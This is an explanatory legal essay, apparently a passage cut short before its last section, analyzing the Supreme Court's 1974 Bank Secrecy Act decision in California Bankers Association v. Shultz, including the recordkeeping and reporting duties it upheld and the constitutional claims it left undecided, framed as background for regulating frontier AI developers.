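# California Bankers Association v. Shultz and the constitutional limits of Bank Secrecy Act duties, with their implications for frontier AI developers

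## What does the Bank Secrecy Act require, and which constitutional rights does it touch?

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the federal law that requires banks and other financial firms to keep records on their customers and report some transactions to the government. A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had challenged the law under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. They lost 6–3, but the majority declined to decide several of their claims because it considered them premature. Lawmakers who write rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are turning to similar tools, such as incident reports and internal safety programs. Whether the Constitution permits those tools depends partly on how far the Court's reasoning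 about banks extends to other firms.

### The 1970 Act and its first regulations

Despite its name, the Bank Secrecy Act limits bank secrecy. The U.S. Congress (1970) enacted it because some larger banks had cut back on photographing the checks they handled, which left investigators without a paper trail, and because Americans were using accounts in countries with strict secrecy laws to evade taxes and hide the proceeds of crime. The Act lets the Secretary of the Treasury require records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings".

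Title I required insured banks to record who held each account and who could sign on it, and to microfilm checks to the extent Treasury required. Treasury's first regulations, in April 1972, required copies of all checks. Treasury then narrowed the rule to checks over $100, effective January 1973, and one of its officials estimated that the change would exempt 90 percent of personal checks. Banks had to copy only checks drawn on themselves, and could skip payroll, dividend and similar checks from accounts that averaged at least 100 checks a month. Financial institutions also had to keep records of loans over $5,000, except those secured by real estate, and of transfers abroad over $10,000. They usually had to keep records for five years.

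Title I did not give investigators automatic access to these files. Congress intended investigators to obtain them through existing legal process, such as a subpoena or summons. Treasury wrote that limit into its regulations, with an exception for checking that banks were following the rules.

Title II dealt with reports, which reach the government without a subpoena or warrant. By the time of the Supreme Court's decision there were three main ones:

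- Anyone who moved more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border on one occasion, or received it from abroad, had to report it. Congress put this figure in the statute itself. Treasury exempted banks, securities dealers and common carriers.
- Anyone subject to U.S. jurisdiction who had a financial interest in a foreign account, or authority over one, had to disclose it on the yearly tax return.
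- Financial institutions had to report domestic cash transactions over $10,000. Here the statute named no amount and left the choice to Treasury.

Banks reported domestic cash transactions on a currency transaction report (CTR), which covered the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number, the same details for anyone the customer was acting for, and a short description of the transaction. Banks did not have to report an established customer whose cash transactions were normal for that customer's business. This kind of reporting existed before 1970. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Treasury had been collecting reports of unusual currency transactions for nearly thirty years. Congress wanted more definite standards for deciding which transactions counted.

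The penalties mattered in the litigation because the Court read the Act as imposing civil and criminal penalties only for violations of Treasury regulations, so nobody could have been penalized if the Secretary had issued none. That reading fits Title I well but Title II less well, because Congress made it a crime to willfully violate "any provision of this title or any regulation under this title" and put the $5,000 border rule in the statute itself. The reading does hold for domestic cash reports, because a bank had nothing to file until Treasury prescribed which transactions to report. The majority therefore judged the reports that Treasury had required and left aside the much wider set that the Act would have allowed.

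The ordinary maximum criminal penalty was a $1,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Under Title II, it rose to a $500,000 fine and five years in prison if the violation furthered another federal crime or was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. A traveler who failed to report money at the border could also forfeit the money.

Both titles also let the Secretary require certain firms to maintain procedures to assure compliance, a power that attracted little notice at the time. Each day and each branch without these procedures counted as a separate violation. Modern compliance programs grew from this kind of provision, but the 1974 majority did not rule on it.

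### What Congress and Treasury added later

The name "Bank Secrecy Act" has come to cover more as the law has grown. According to a note in the U.S. Code, people have used it for Title I, Title II, both together, and the part of Title 31 into which Congress later moved Title II. FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act* also applies the name to later amendments and related statutes. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau, created in 1990, that writes and enforces the rules.

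Most of the dates below come from the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), a manual for examiners, and from FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Congress made money laundering a federal crime, banned "structuring" (splitting up transactions to avoid a CTR), and directed banks to set up compliance procedures. |
| 1989 | Treasury issued rules for geographic targeting orders (GTOs), which temporarily add record or report duties for firms in a named area. |
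| 1992 | Congress authorized Treasury to require reports of suspicious transactions, and barred firms from telling the people involved. |
| 1996 | Treasury required banks to file these reports, now known as suspicious activity reports (SARs). |
| 2001 | The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, extended compliance programs to all financial institutions and widened the power to issue GTOs. |
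| 2011 | FinCEN's expanded secrecy rule took effect. It covers any information that could indicate that a SAR exists. |
| 2016 | FinCEN required banks, brokers and some other firms to identify the people who own their corporate customers, with compliance due by May 2018. |
| 2020 | Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which called for companies to report their owners to FinCEN directly. |

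Treasury delayed the 2001 extension for many non-bank businesses until it had written rules for them. FinCEN dates the program duty to 2005 for jewelers and certain insurers and to 2012 for non-bank mortgage lenders.

The SAR changed the character of the system more than any of the other additions. A CTR depends only on whether the cash exceeds $10,000, but to file a SAR, a bank has to form a judgment about its customer and put it in writing. Firms now file roughly 4 million SARs a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Secrecy Act & Anti-Money Laundering*. The justices who decided the 1974 case considered none of these additions, so it would be a mistake to read their decision as approval of the BSA in its present form.

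The thresholds are still changing, in both directions. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a September requirement that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000. (Money services businesses include check cashers and money transmitters.) That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and to cover cryptocurrency (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

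### Four kinds of duty

The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists customer identification, recordkeeping, reporting and compliance programs as key elements of the BSA framework. A slightly different division suits the constitutional questions better. Customer identification can go under recordkeeping, because it largely consists of making and keeping records. The ban on revealing SARs needs its own heading, because it restricts what a firm can say.

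| Duty | What the firm must do | Right it mainly engages |
|---|---|---|
| Recordkeeping | Make and retain records that the government can see only by a further legal step, such as a subpoena | Freedom from unreasonable seizures (Fourth Amendment) |
| Reporting | Send information to the government without a subpoena or warrant | Freedom from unreasonable searches (Fourth Amendment), with self-incrimination and compelled speech close behind |
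| Program | Set up internal policies, staff, training and audits meant to secure compliance | Due process (Fifth Amendment) |
| Secrecy | Reveal neither that it filed a report nor what the report said | Freedom of speech (First Amendment) |

A single visit to a bank can trigger all four duties. Suppose a customer arrives with $12,000 in cash. The teller checks and records the customer's identity, and the bank has to file a CTR. On hearing this, the customer asks to deposit $9,000 today and the rest tomorrow. The teller, trained through the bank's compliance program, recognizes possible structuring and alerts the compliance officer. The bank files a SAR, and nobody there may tell the customer that it exists. A court could uphold the first steps and still doubt that this ban on disclosure is constitutional.

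Of the Act's duties, the compliance program requirements are the least closely tied to a specific constitutional right. No clause of the Bill of Rights deals with how a firm organizes itself, so a challenger has to argue that the requirements are arbitrary or that a mandatory written policy is compelled speech.

### The constitutional terms

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Officials conduct a search when they intrude on something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, or physically interfere with property to get information. They seize property when they take it or meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. An order to hand over papers can also fall under the amendment. Bank customers have difficulty claiming its protection because of the third-party doctrine, which holds that a person generally has no Fourth Amendment protection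 for information given to someone else.

The Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination prevents the government from forcing people to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. It protects only individuals, not corporations, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in 1974, and a depositor cannot invoke it merely because a bank's own records are damaging. The amendment's Due Process Clause, as the banks invoked it, bars laws that impose arbitrary burdens.

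The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. Compelled speech is speech that the law forces a person or firm to make, and courts are more wary of compelled opinions than of compelled statements of plain fact. Freedom of association is the right to join with others to advance shared beliefs. It can limit forced disclosure of a group's membership, and the ACLU feared that its bank records would expose its members and donors. A prior restraint is a legal order or rule that forbids speech before it occurs. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the fact, because a prior restraint keeps the public from hearing the speech at all.

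Standing requires a plaintiff to show a real and immediate injury of their own. The depositors in the 1974 case had not alleged any cash transaction over $10,000, so they lacked standing to contest the domestic reporting rule. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in general, not only as applied to one party. Such challenges are hard to win because the challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid applications or, in free speech cases, that its invalid applications are substantial relative to its valid ones.

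Finally, courts do not ask for the same justification from every law. How much they demand is the level of scrutiny, and there are four main ones:

- Rational-basis review asks only whether the law is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Nearly all laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny asks for an important aim and a close fit between the aim and the means. In speech cases, the law may not burden substantially more speech than the aim requires.
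- Exacting scrutiny, which courts use mainly for compelled disclosure, asks for a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest, and for a rule narrowly tailored to that interest.
- Strict scrutiny asks for a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive.

The level of scrutiny a court chooses often decides the case. On the banks' due process claim, the 1974 majority looked for a "sufficient connection" between the problem Congress had identified and the records it required. That test is near the lenient end of the scale, though the majority did not organize its analysis by levels of scrutiny.

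## Why did the Supreme Court uphold the recordkeeping and reporting duties in 1974?

The Court upheld both duties largely because Treasury had used its powers narrowly. Investigators still needed legal process to see the banks' records, and the domestic reports covered only large cash transactions. The majority also relied on three facts about banking: banks were parties to the transactions, many already kept similar records, and the bank that sued had federal deposit insurance. Some of the holdings depended heavily on these facts, while others would apply to almost any corporation.

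### The parties and the 1972 ruling

Two suits began in June 1972, a few weeks before Treasury's first regulations took effect. The California Bankers Association, which had 158 member banks, brought one, and the ACLU, Security National Bank and several bank customers brought the other. The customers included Fortney H. Stark Jr., the president of Security National, who had entered Congress by the time the Supreme Court heard the case. Four customers had accounts abroad, and one of them had repeatedly sent more than $5,000 out of the country. Charles Marson, the ACLU lawyer who argued for this group, was also a plaintiff. He told the Court that this made the complaint easier to verify (U.S. Supreme Court, *California Bankers Association v. George P. Shultz*, transcript of oral argument, January 1974).

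A three-judge federal court in California heard the two suits together. The U.S. District Court's *Stark v. Connally* (1972) followed on September 11 of that year and gave each side part of what it wanted. (John Connally was the Treasury Secretary whom the plaintiffs had sued. George Shultz later took his place.)

The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum of Decision* upheld the recordkeeping duty in little more than a sentence. It upheld the foreign reporting duties because they covered a narrow area, courts had traditionally given the executive more room where foreign nations were involved, and the Act had some procedural protections, such as a provision for search warrants.

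The domestic reports troubled the judges more. Treasury had asked only for banks' reports of large cash transactions, but the Act allowed it to demand the details of almost any payment, in any amount, from the customer as well as the bank. The judges acknowledged earlier rulings that customers have no rights in a bank's records. But in those cases investigators had used a summons, subpoena or warrant to seek the bank's own records for a specific inquiry, and the Act did not require any of these conditions for domestic reports.

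The judges also relied on testimony from the government's own witnesses in ruling against it. An Assistant Treasury Secretary had testified that Americans wrote more than 20 billion checks a year and that only a small percentage were likely to help any investigation. His testimony concerned the copying of checks, a duty the same judges upheld. With one judge dissenting, the court blocked enforcement of the domestic reporting provisions.

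Both sides appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which took three appeals together.

| Appeal | Who appealed | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 72-985 | California Bankers Association | The recordkeeping duty | The duty stood |
| No. 72-1196 | Security National Bank, the ACLU, Stark and other customers | The recordkeeping duty and the foreign reports | Both stood |
| No. 72-1073 | The Treasury Secretary | The order blocking domestic reports | The Court reversed it |

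The U.S. Supreme Court decided *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* on April 1, 1974. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a majority of six, two of whom also warned about wider domestic reports. Three justices dissented. Page numbers in parentheses below refer to volume 416 of the *United States Reports*, where the case begins at page 21.

The majority seriously doubted whether the bankers' association could sue, since it was not a bank and had no duties under the regulations. It did not decide the question, because Security National clearly could sue and raised the same issues (pp. 44–45).

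### Why the Court judged the regulations and not the Act

The U.S. Supreme Court first rejected the District Court's focus on what Treasury could require under the Act and reviewed what Treasury had actually required (p. 64). The majority read the Act as penalizing only breaches of regulations, so a ruling on regulations that Treasury had never written would have come close to an advisory opinion, which federal courts do not give.

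The majority also reviewed the regulations as they stood in 1974, not as they had stood when the District Court ruled. This helped the government because Treasury had since narrowed them. It had exempted small checks from copying and deleted a clause that let the Secretary impose additional record and report duties by written order. The plaintiffs argued that the clause had allowed the Secretary to demand immediate reports of everything in the banks' files. The majority replied that the clause was gone and that the Secretary had never used it this way. It also doubted that he could have, since Congress had meant investigators to obtain the records only through normal legal process (pp. 53–54).

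John Anderson, who argued for the bankers' association, told the justices that he used the phrase "currently in force" deliberately, because the Secretary could change the dollar amount at any time. That risk remains under the majority's approach, because a broad grant of power does not by itself invalidate a narrow regulation, and a challenger has to wait until the agency acts more broadly.

This step depended on how Congress had drafted the law, not on anything particular to banks. If Congress had written the whole duty into the statute and attached penalties directly to it, the Court would have had to judge the statute's own words.

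### Due process: why the banks had to keep the records

The banks argued that the recordkeeping duty had no rational connection to the Act's aims and that it burdened them unreasonably by making them the government's agents in watching their customers (pp. 42–45).

Rehnquist treated such duties as ordinary. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court had allowed Congress to make employers record wages and hours. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), it had upheld recordkeeping rules for businesses under wartime price controls. The banks argued that those records helped officials check the recordkeeper's own compliance, while bank records would help them check on other people.

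The majority first responded that Congress could have gone much further. It could have banned checks from interstate commerce. The banks themselves conceded that it could also have made it a crime to send criminal proceeds by check and required everyone who sent checks to keep a record (p. 47). But that concession concerned records kept by the people who sent the money, so the majority still had to explain why Congress could put the duty on banks.

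The Court pointed to tax law, which already required many firms to report on other people. Corporations reported the dividends they paid, brokers reported their customers' gains and losses, and banks reported interest (p. 47). Anderson had struggled with this comparison at oral argument. He first explained dividend reports as a check on the company itself, which he thought could deduct dividends from its taxable income. Justice Potter Stewart pointed out that it could not, so the reports made the company monitor its shareholders. Anderson conceded this but argued that dividend reports at least served one identifiable goal, collecting tax, whereas the BSA served every criminal, tax and regulatory law at once. He said this left courts with nothing definite to weigh the burden against. Justice Byron White asked whether serving several laws might instead make the duty more justified.

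The majority then reasoned that a bank is a party to any check drawn on it and has obligations to the person receiving the money once it accepts or pays the check. Banks had also profited greatly from the public's willingness to use checks. The majority concluded that banks were therefore not "conscripted neutrals" and that Congress could reasonably choose them as the party easiest to identify (pp. 48–49).

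Dybvig (1975), in *Searches and Seizures*, criticized this part of the opinion on two grounds. First, the tax provisions all helped to enforce a substantive tax law, while the bank records served no such law. Second, a bank that honors a check is the payer only in a technical sense, since it passes on a customer's money. The first objection is not very strong, because the majority had already held that Congress may decide that records alone will serve its purpose (p. 48), and tax enforcement was one of the Act's stated aims. The second is stronger. A company that reports a dividend knows why it paid the money, but a bank usually does not know what a check was for. The majority admitted that a bank is not privy to the background of the transaction. Its argument therefore rested on the bank's legal role in the payment and the bank's profit from such payments, not on the bank's knowledge of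 what the customer was doing.

#### The link between records and crime

The majority found ample testimony that copies of checks and other records would help to enforce tax, regulatory and criminal laws. It accepted that a substantial portion of checks might never be useful, but noted that Treasury had exempted the smallest ones (p. 49, note 21). The banks called the exemption meaningless because microfilm cameras could not tell small checks from large ones. The majority answered that banks could sort the checks first, and that a bank that filmed everything did so by choice. This was a generous reading of thin evidence, as Lawrence Wallace, who argued for the government, had told the justices that the record contained relatively little on the point because the exemption came after the District Court's ruling.

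This did not matter much under the "sufficient connection" test, which called only for a reasonable link between the crimes Congress was worried about and the type of record Treasury required. Treasury did not have to show that most of the copies would be useful, or that it had chosen the least burdensome way of getting them.

#### The cost to banks

The majority gave little attention to the banks' cost argument, calling it half-hearted and noting that they had cited no precedent for it (p. 50). The only cost figures in the record came from the Bank of America, which spent $392,000 in 1971 to comply with the microfilming requirements, including start-up costs. The bank had 997 branches, $29 billion in deposits and net income of more than $178 million (note 22). The expense was about 0.22 percent of net income, or roughly $390 per branch.

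Congress had also heard estimates that filming a check would cost from about 0.05 cents at large banks to 0.15 cents at small ones. At those rates, filming 20 billion checks would have cost the industry between $10 million and $30 million. A Senate committee had compared the estimates with a normal service charge of ten cents a check.

*Of Records and Reports* had already disputed that comparison in 1973, after the District Court's ruling. Most banks charged less than ten cents, or nothing, to commercial customers and to private customers who kept a minimum balance. The paper also argued that banks would have to copy each check twice, when a customer deposited it and when it was paid. This second point does not hold for the regulations that the Supreme Court reviewed, which required a bank to copy only checks drawn on itself.

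The figures have other weaknesses. The Bank of America spent its $392,000 before Treasury had issued any regulations, so the sum does not measure the cost of the rules under review. It was also one of the largest banks in the country, and its costs are a poor guide to those of small banks, which paid three times as much per check according to estimates Congress heard. Banks had expenses besides filming, too. At oral argument, one justice raised the cost of storing the film for years and finding particular items when an agency asked for them. Wallace acknowledged that the hearings had produced no complete breakdown of costs. He added that banks received no compensation but could deduct the costs from their taxes.

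Still, these gaps would probably not have changed the result. Even if the Bank of America's expense had been several times as large, it would have been a small share of the bank's income, and the House committee expected little extra cost because many banks already kept such records. The Court did not say how high a cost would have to be to violate due process, because the banks had not come close enough to that point.

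#### Deposit insurance as a condition

The majority also answered the objection about cost by pointing to federal deposit insurance. Security National had this insurance, and no bank in the case claimed to be without it. The majority reasoned that, for insured banks, Congress was "simply imposing a condition on the spending of public funds". The majority therefore declined to consider what questions would have arisen if Congress had imposed the recordkeeping duty under its interstate commerce power alone (p. 50).

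This seems inconsistent with the preceding pages, where the majority relied on that same power to explain why Congress could require the records. The two passages are consistent if the insurance point applies only to the burden on banks. On that reading, Congress may legislate about checks because they move in commerce, and an insured bank is in a weak position to complain about the cost because it receives a federal benefit in return. Dybvig's summary, that the cost holding rests on the insurance condition alone, is too narrow because the majority also found the costs "far from unreasonable" in themselves. But the majority left open the position of firms without federal insurance, even though the Act allowed Treasury to extend similar duties to currency exchanges, money transmitters and credit card companies. Fewer other businesses share deposit insurance than any other feature of banks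 mentioned in the opinion.

### The Fourth Amendment and compelled records

The customers mainly argued that when a bank copies a check because the government orders it to, the bank acts as the government's agent and the copying is a seizure. Marson objected only to records that would not have existed without the Act, not to those a bank kept for its own reasons, such as protecting itself against a lawsuit.

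The government replied that a bank was like an informant who chooses to pass on what a friend has told him. Marson pointed out that the banks were challenging the duty in court and faced prison if they disobeyed it. He also doubted that customers chose freely to confide in banks, since they would otherwise have to carry cash to everyone they owed money.

The majority took another route. It agreed that banks made the records under compulsion, but held that in doing so a bank "neither searches nor seizes records in which the depositor has a Fourth Amendment right" (p. 54). On this view it made little difference whether the bank was acting for the government, because the bank was taking nothing that the amendment protected for the customer. The majority gave several reasons (pp. 52–54):

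- The regulations did not require banks to disclose any of the records. Investigators had to use existing legal process.
- The records concerned transactions to which the bank was itself a party.
- Many banks had kept such records voluntarily, which suggested that they were useful to the banks' own business.
- The Court had long held that a tax summons to a bank did not violate the rights of the customer under investigation.

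The first reason, which separates keeping a record from handing it over, was the most important. It had little to do with banks and would cover any firm whose files the government could reach only by a further legal step. Requiring that step gave customers less protection in practice than it might seem. Bloch noted that a subpoena or summons, unlike a warrant, can be issued without a judge's approval. Marson told the Court that bank employees often gave investigators what they asked for without a summons, and that customers seldom learned of a summons in time to contest it. The majority did not treat these practices as part of the regulations' effect.

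The other three reasons did draw on banking, and the evidence on voluntary recordkeeping was mixed. Anderson told the justices that practice varied enormously. The Bank of America, for example, filmed checks but kept the film for only ten to forty days, while Treasury now required banks to keep most records for five years. Several justices had assumed that banks routinely kept such copies. One recalled that in private practice he had never had trouble getting a check record by subpoena, and asked whether Congress was simply preserving an adequate voluntary system. Wallace said that this was Congress's main aim.

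Marson's distinction between voluntary and compelled records would have been hard to apply anyway, as he partly admitted. A few years after the regulations took effect, nobody could have proved which checks a particular bank would have copied without them. The majority's approach avoided that question. It also treated customers the same whether or not the bank would have kept the record without the regulations, a view of bank records that the Court developed two years later in *United States v. Miller*.

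### Why the foreign reports stood

The government receives reports without a subpoena, so the majority could not rely on legal process here. The duty also applied to individuals as well as firms, and several plaintiffs plainly had to comply with it. This is the only reporting duty the Court upheld on the merits against individuals' Fourth Amendment claims.

The plaintiffs relied on two precedents. In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the Court struck down a law that pressed people to produce private papers in customs and tax cases. In *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), it condemned a warrant that let officers search a home for almost any writing about the Communist Party of Texas. The plaintiffs argued that the foreign reports were equally indiscriminate.

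The majority held that a duty to report does not in itself violate the Fourth Amendment. Taxpayers had been reporting their own income to the government for about sixty years, and in 1911 the Court had upheld a law that required corporations to file returns which the government then made public (pp. 59–60). *Boyd* had also made an exception for books that the law required people to keep for revenue officers. The majority distinguished *Stanford* because Treasury's rules did not allow officials to rummage through anyone's papers, and because "the information sought is about commerce, not literature" (p. 62).

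The majority considered it "of primary importance" that the transactions crossed national borders. Officers may stop travelers at the border and examine their belongings, and the government may require people to report their income. The majority therefore saw no reason why the government could not also require a report of $5,000 in cash crossing the border (pp. 62–63). It added that Treasury had selected transactions that involved substantial sums and offered the greatest opportunity for evading the law. It did not adopt the District Court's theory that the executive has more freedom to conduct surveillance where foreign relations are involved (p. 59).

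The border argument supports the report on cash carried across the border better than it supports the yearly report on foreign accounts. A person who carries cash through customs is in much the same position as any other traveler with luggage, but a person who owns a Swiss account may have moved nothing across a border that year. The comparison with income tax is a stronger justification for the account report, and it is a close comparison because people disclosed their foreign accounts on their tax returns.

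These arguments depended on foreign commerce, tax and the size of the sums, and hardly at all on banks, which Treasury had exempted from the $5,000 rule. The contrast between commerce and literature, however, limits how far the reasoning extends. The majority was comparing financial particulars with books and political writings, and it did not have to decide how the amendment would apply to a report that contained some of each.

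### Why the domestic reports stood

The domestic reports involved no border, so the majority needed a rule about what the government may demand from businesses. It found one in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950).

That case arose from a Federal Trade Commission order telling twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain practices in pricing, producing and selling salt. An appeals court upheld the order with changes, and the companies reported that they had complied. About four years later the Commission asked for further, much more detailed reports, including complete statements of prices and terms of sale, though it had no evidence of a new violation. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, arguing that the Commission was on a fishing expedition.

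Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, was willing to assume that it was. Courts may not go fishing for evidence, he reasoned, but an agency is more like a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. Corporations also have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals. Government gives them their legal existence and their access to interstate commerce, and "favors from government often carry with them an enhanced measure of regulation".

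Jackson's test for such a demand has three parts. The 1974 majority quoted it without working through the parts one by one (p. 67), but its findings match them fairly well:

- The inquiry must be within the agency's authority. The Act expressly allowed Treasury to require reports of currency transactions from financial institutions.
- The demand must not be too indefinite. Treasury had set a figure of $10,000 and issued a form that listed what the bank had to supply.
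- The information must be reasonably relevant. Congress had concluded that people were misusing large cash transactions, and the reports covered only abnormally large ones.

The exemption for established customers was the least definite part of the rule, because each bank had to judge what was normal for a customer's business. Anderson complained that banks could face criminal penalties for guessing wrong. A justice replied that a bank in doubt could always file. Anderson agreed, but warned that Treasury would then receive a great many reports it could not use. He also said his objection to the reports was really about the Fourth Amendment, not vagueness.

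The test is easy to satisfy, but it has limits. In *Morton Salt*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an inquiry could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to any proper subject, that it exceeded the agency's power. The Court also expected a company that found a demand excessive to ask the agency for changes before going to court. The two salt companies had instead denied that the Commission could order any such report.

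The majority passed quickly over the differences between the bank reports and the salt reports. The salt companies were reporting on their own conduct, under an order addressed to them, after the Commission had found that they had broken the law. Banks had to report on their customers continuously, with no finding against anyone. The majority dealt with the main difference by returning to the bank's role, saying that a bank was "not a mere stranger or bystander" because it took part in each transaction, earned some of its income from such business, and might already have kept similar records for its own purposes (p. 66).

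The majority conceded that the form probably required more information than a bank would collect for its own purposes, so to that extent the rule made banks question their customers in order to inform the government. The majority accepted this because the extra information was limited, clearly described and related to a reasonable judgment by Congress (pp. 66–67). Treasury's earlier rules, from the 1940s, had used the same $10,000 figure for unusual transactions. They had also covered smaller ones in large bills, at first those of $1,000 or more in bills of $50 and up, and from 1952 those of $2,500 or more in bills of $100 and up (note 12).

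The holding combined a general rule about corporations with facts specific to banks. The three-part test came from Morton Salt, a case about the salt trade, and applies to any organization doing business in interstate commerce. The facts about banks mattered because the reports concerned other people. A firm that had to report only on itself would be closer to Morton Salt than the banks were, and the government would have less need to show that the firm was a party to anyone else's dealings. A firm would have a better argument than the banks had if it were required to report on strangers or to gather information it never saw in its own business.

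The holding covers only the banks' own Fourth Amendment rights, since the depositors lacked standing to contest the domestic reports (pp. 67–69).

### Self-incrimination and the Act's criminal purpose

Marson argued that the BSA differed from every earlier record or report law because its main purpose was criminal enforcement. Tax and wage records could occasionally help prosecutors, but Congress had wanted them for civil purposes. He concluded that the BSA should be subject to the stricter standards of criminal investigation, such as warrants and probable cause.

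The majority agreed that criminal enforcement had been prominent in legislators' minds, but thought Congress had been equally concerned with civil liability. It rejected Marson's conclusion, reasoning that Congress may legislate to enforce existing criminal laws just as it may create new ones, and that this aim does not cast "any generalized pall of constitutional suspicion" over a statute (pp. 76–77). The Bill of Rights still applied, but the plaintiffs had to show that the duty violated a particular right.

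The majority rejected the banks' self-incrimination claim in a few sentences because corporations cannot invoke the privilege. The Court had held this since *Hale v. Henkel* in 1906, and the 1974 opinion gives no new reason for the rule (p. 55). As the Court had explained in *Morton Salt*, the government can therefore force a corporation to disclose information that an individual could withhold, or could reveal only in return for immunity from prosecution.

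The depositors had the privilege against self-incrimination, but could not use it against a bank's records, because the law compelled the bank, not them, to make and produce the evidence (p. 55). The Court had applied the same principle a year earlier in *Couch v. United States*, where a taxpayer tried to stop the tax authorities from obtaining records held by an accountant. The majority declined to decide the depositors' self-incrimination claims against the reports because it considered those claims premature.

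These two holdings depended less on banking than any of the others. The first rested on the bank being an organization, so it would apply equally to a salt company. It would not defeat a claim by a sole proprietor, who is legally the same person as the business and can invoke the privilege as an individual. The second rested on who had to make and produce the record. If Treasury had required customers to keep copies of their own checks for investigators, the majority could not have rejected their claim on this ground.

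## Which constitutional questions did the 1974 decision leave open?

The Court left open most of the bank customers' claims. It rejected their Fourth Amendment objections to the records and the foreign reports. It did not decide whether the domestic reports violated their rights, whether the reports forced them to incriminate themselves, or whether any of the Act's duties infringed freedom of association. It also did not consider whether a compulsory report is compelled speech, or whether the government could stop a bank from telling a customer about a report.

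People often cite the decision for more than this, and its ending makes the mistake easy. The U.S. Supreme Court closed by saying that, on "the record in these appeals" (p. 77), the plaintiffs had failed to state a claim under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. That record contained few facts about the customers, but a reader who overlooks the limit can take the statement as a general ruling on all three amendments.

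| Claim the Court did not decide | Reason | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records could expose the ACLU's members | Nobody had tried to obtain the records | 55–57 |
| Reports could expose the ACLU's members | The ACLU had not alleged any dealings that required a report | 75–76 |
| Domestic reports are unreasonable searches of customers | No customer had alleged a cash transaction over $10,000 | 67–69 |
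| Customers have a right to know about domestic reports | Same reason | 69–70 |
| Reports force customers to incriminate themselves | No customer had alleged that a report would be incriminating | 71–75 |
| The recordkeeping duty weakens customers' ability to contest a tax summons | No summons had been issued | 51–52 |

In footnote 28, the majority said it did not "mean to imply that such claims would be meritorious" if someone with standing brought them. Neither the government nor a challenger can therefore cite the case as support on whether domestic reports violate customers' constitutional rights.

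### Customers and the domestic reports

The Court left the question about domestic reports open because of how the plaintiffs had drafted their complaints. Any depositor could challenge the recordkeeping rules, because they affected every depositor to some degree. But an ordinary depositor might never handle more than $10,000 in cash, and the majority refused to assume that any of the plaintiffs would (p. 68).

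The majority also refused to let the banks raise the claim on their customers' behalf. Justice William Douglas would have let them, noting in dissent that the Court had allowed a church school to assert the rights of parents and a distributor of contraceptives to assert the rights of unmarried people (p. 80).

A customer who deposited $12,000 in cash could have brought the same Fourth Amendment claim in a new case. That claim became much harder to win after the Court held in *United States v. Miller* (Powell, 1976) that depositors have no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records of their accounts.

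### The ACLU's members

The ACLU relied on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights organization to hand over its membership lists. The ACLU argued that copies of supporters' checks could serve as such a list.

The majority accepted that an organization can defend its members' anonymity, and that the government needs an overriding interest to compel disclosure. But in each of the earlier cases, officials had already served a subpoena or summons. The majority said it could not weigh the members' interest against the government's without an actual demand for the ACLU's records (p. 56). It thought the threat more remote than in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), where the Court had declined to rule on the Army's system for collecting and distributing information.

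The ACLU argued that it might never learn of a demand for its bank records. The majority responded that the record showed no attempt, formal or informal, to obtain them. It expressed no opinion on whether the Act or the Constitution would require notice to the ACLU if someone made such an attempt (note 26).

The ACLU had a somewhat better argument against the reports. The majority admitted that this claim was less speculative because the reports go straight to the government. But the complaint alleged only that the ACLU had accounts at a Wells Fargo office in San Francisco, not that it regularly handled large amounts of cash, moved money across the border or had an account abroad (p. 76). An advocacy group that did any of these things would have presented the question much more clearly.

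### Compelled speech and customer notification

The majority discussed only First Amendment claims about anonymity. One of the appeals had cited free speech as well as free association, but the majority did not ask whether ordering a bank to fill out a form compels it to speak, so it did not choose a level of scrutiny for such an order. Courts do not normally treat silence on a question as a ruling, and the Supreme Court developed most of its law on compelled disclosure by businesses after 1974. The majority's contrast between commerce and literature was part of its Fourth Amendment analysis, not a First Amendment ruling.

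The case also did not involve a ban on speaking. The plaintiffs complained instead that the regulations did not require banks to tell customers that a report would go to the government. The majority held that this omission violated no right of the banks, citing as a reason that they were "left free to adopt whatever customer notification procedures they desire" (p. 70). A bank in 1974 could have told its customers about every CTR it filed. The decision therefore gives no direct support to the later ban on revealing SARs.

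Congress may have expected customers to take part in the reporting. Under the Act, the bank and another party to the transaction were to sign or make the report "as the Secretary may require". The House committee read this as requiring both to file, while the Senate committee thought Treasury could choose between them (note 29). The majority held only that Treasury could demand a report from the bank and left the customers' side of the argument undecided.

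### Self-incrimination, in 1974 and afterwards

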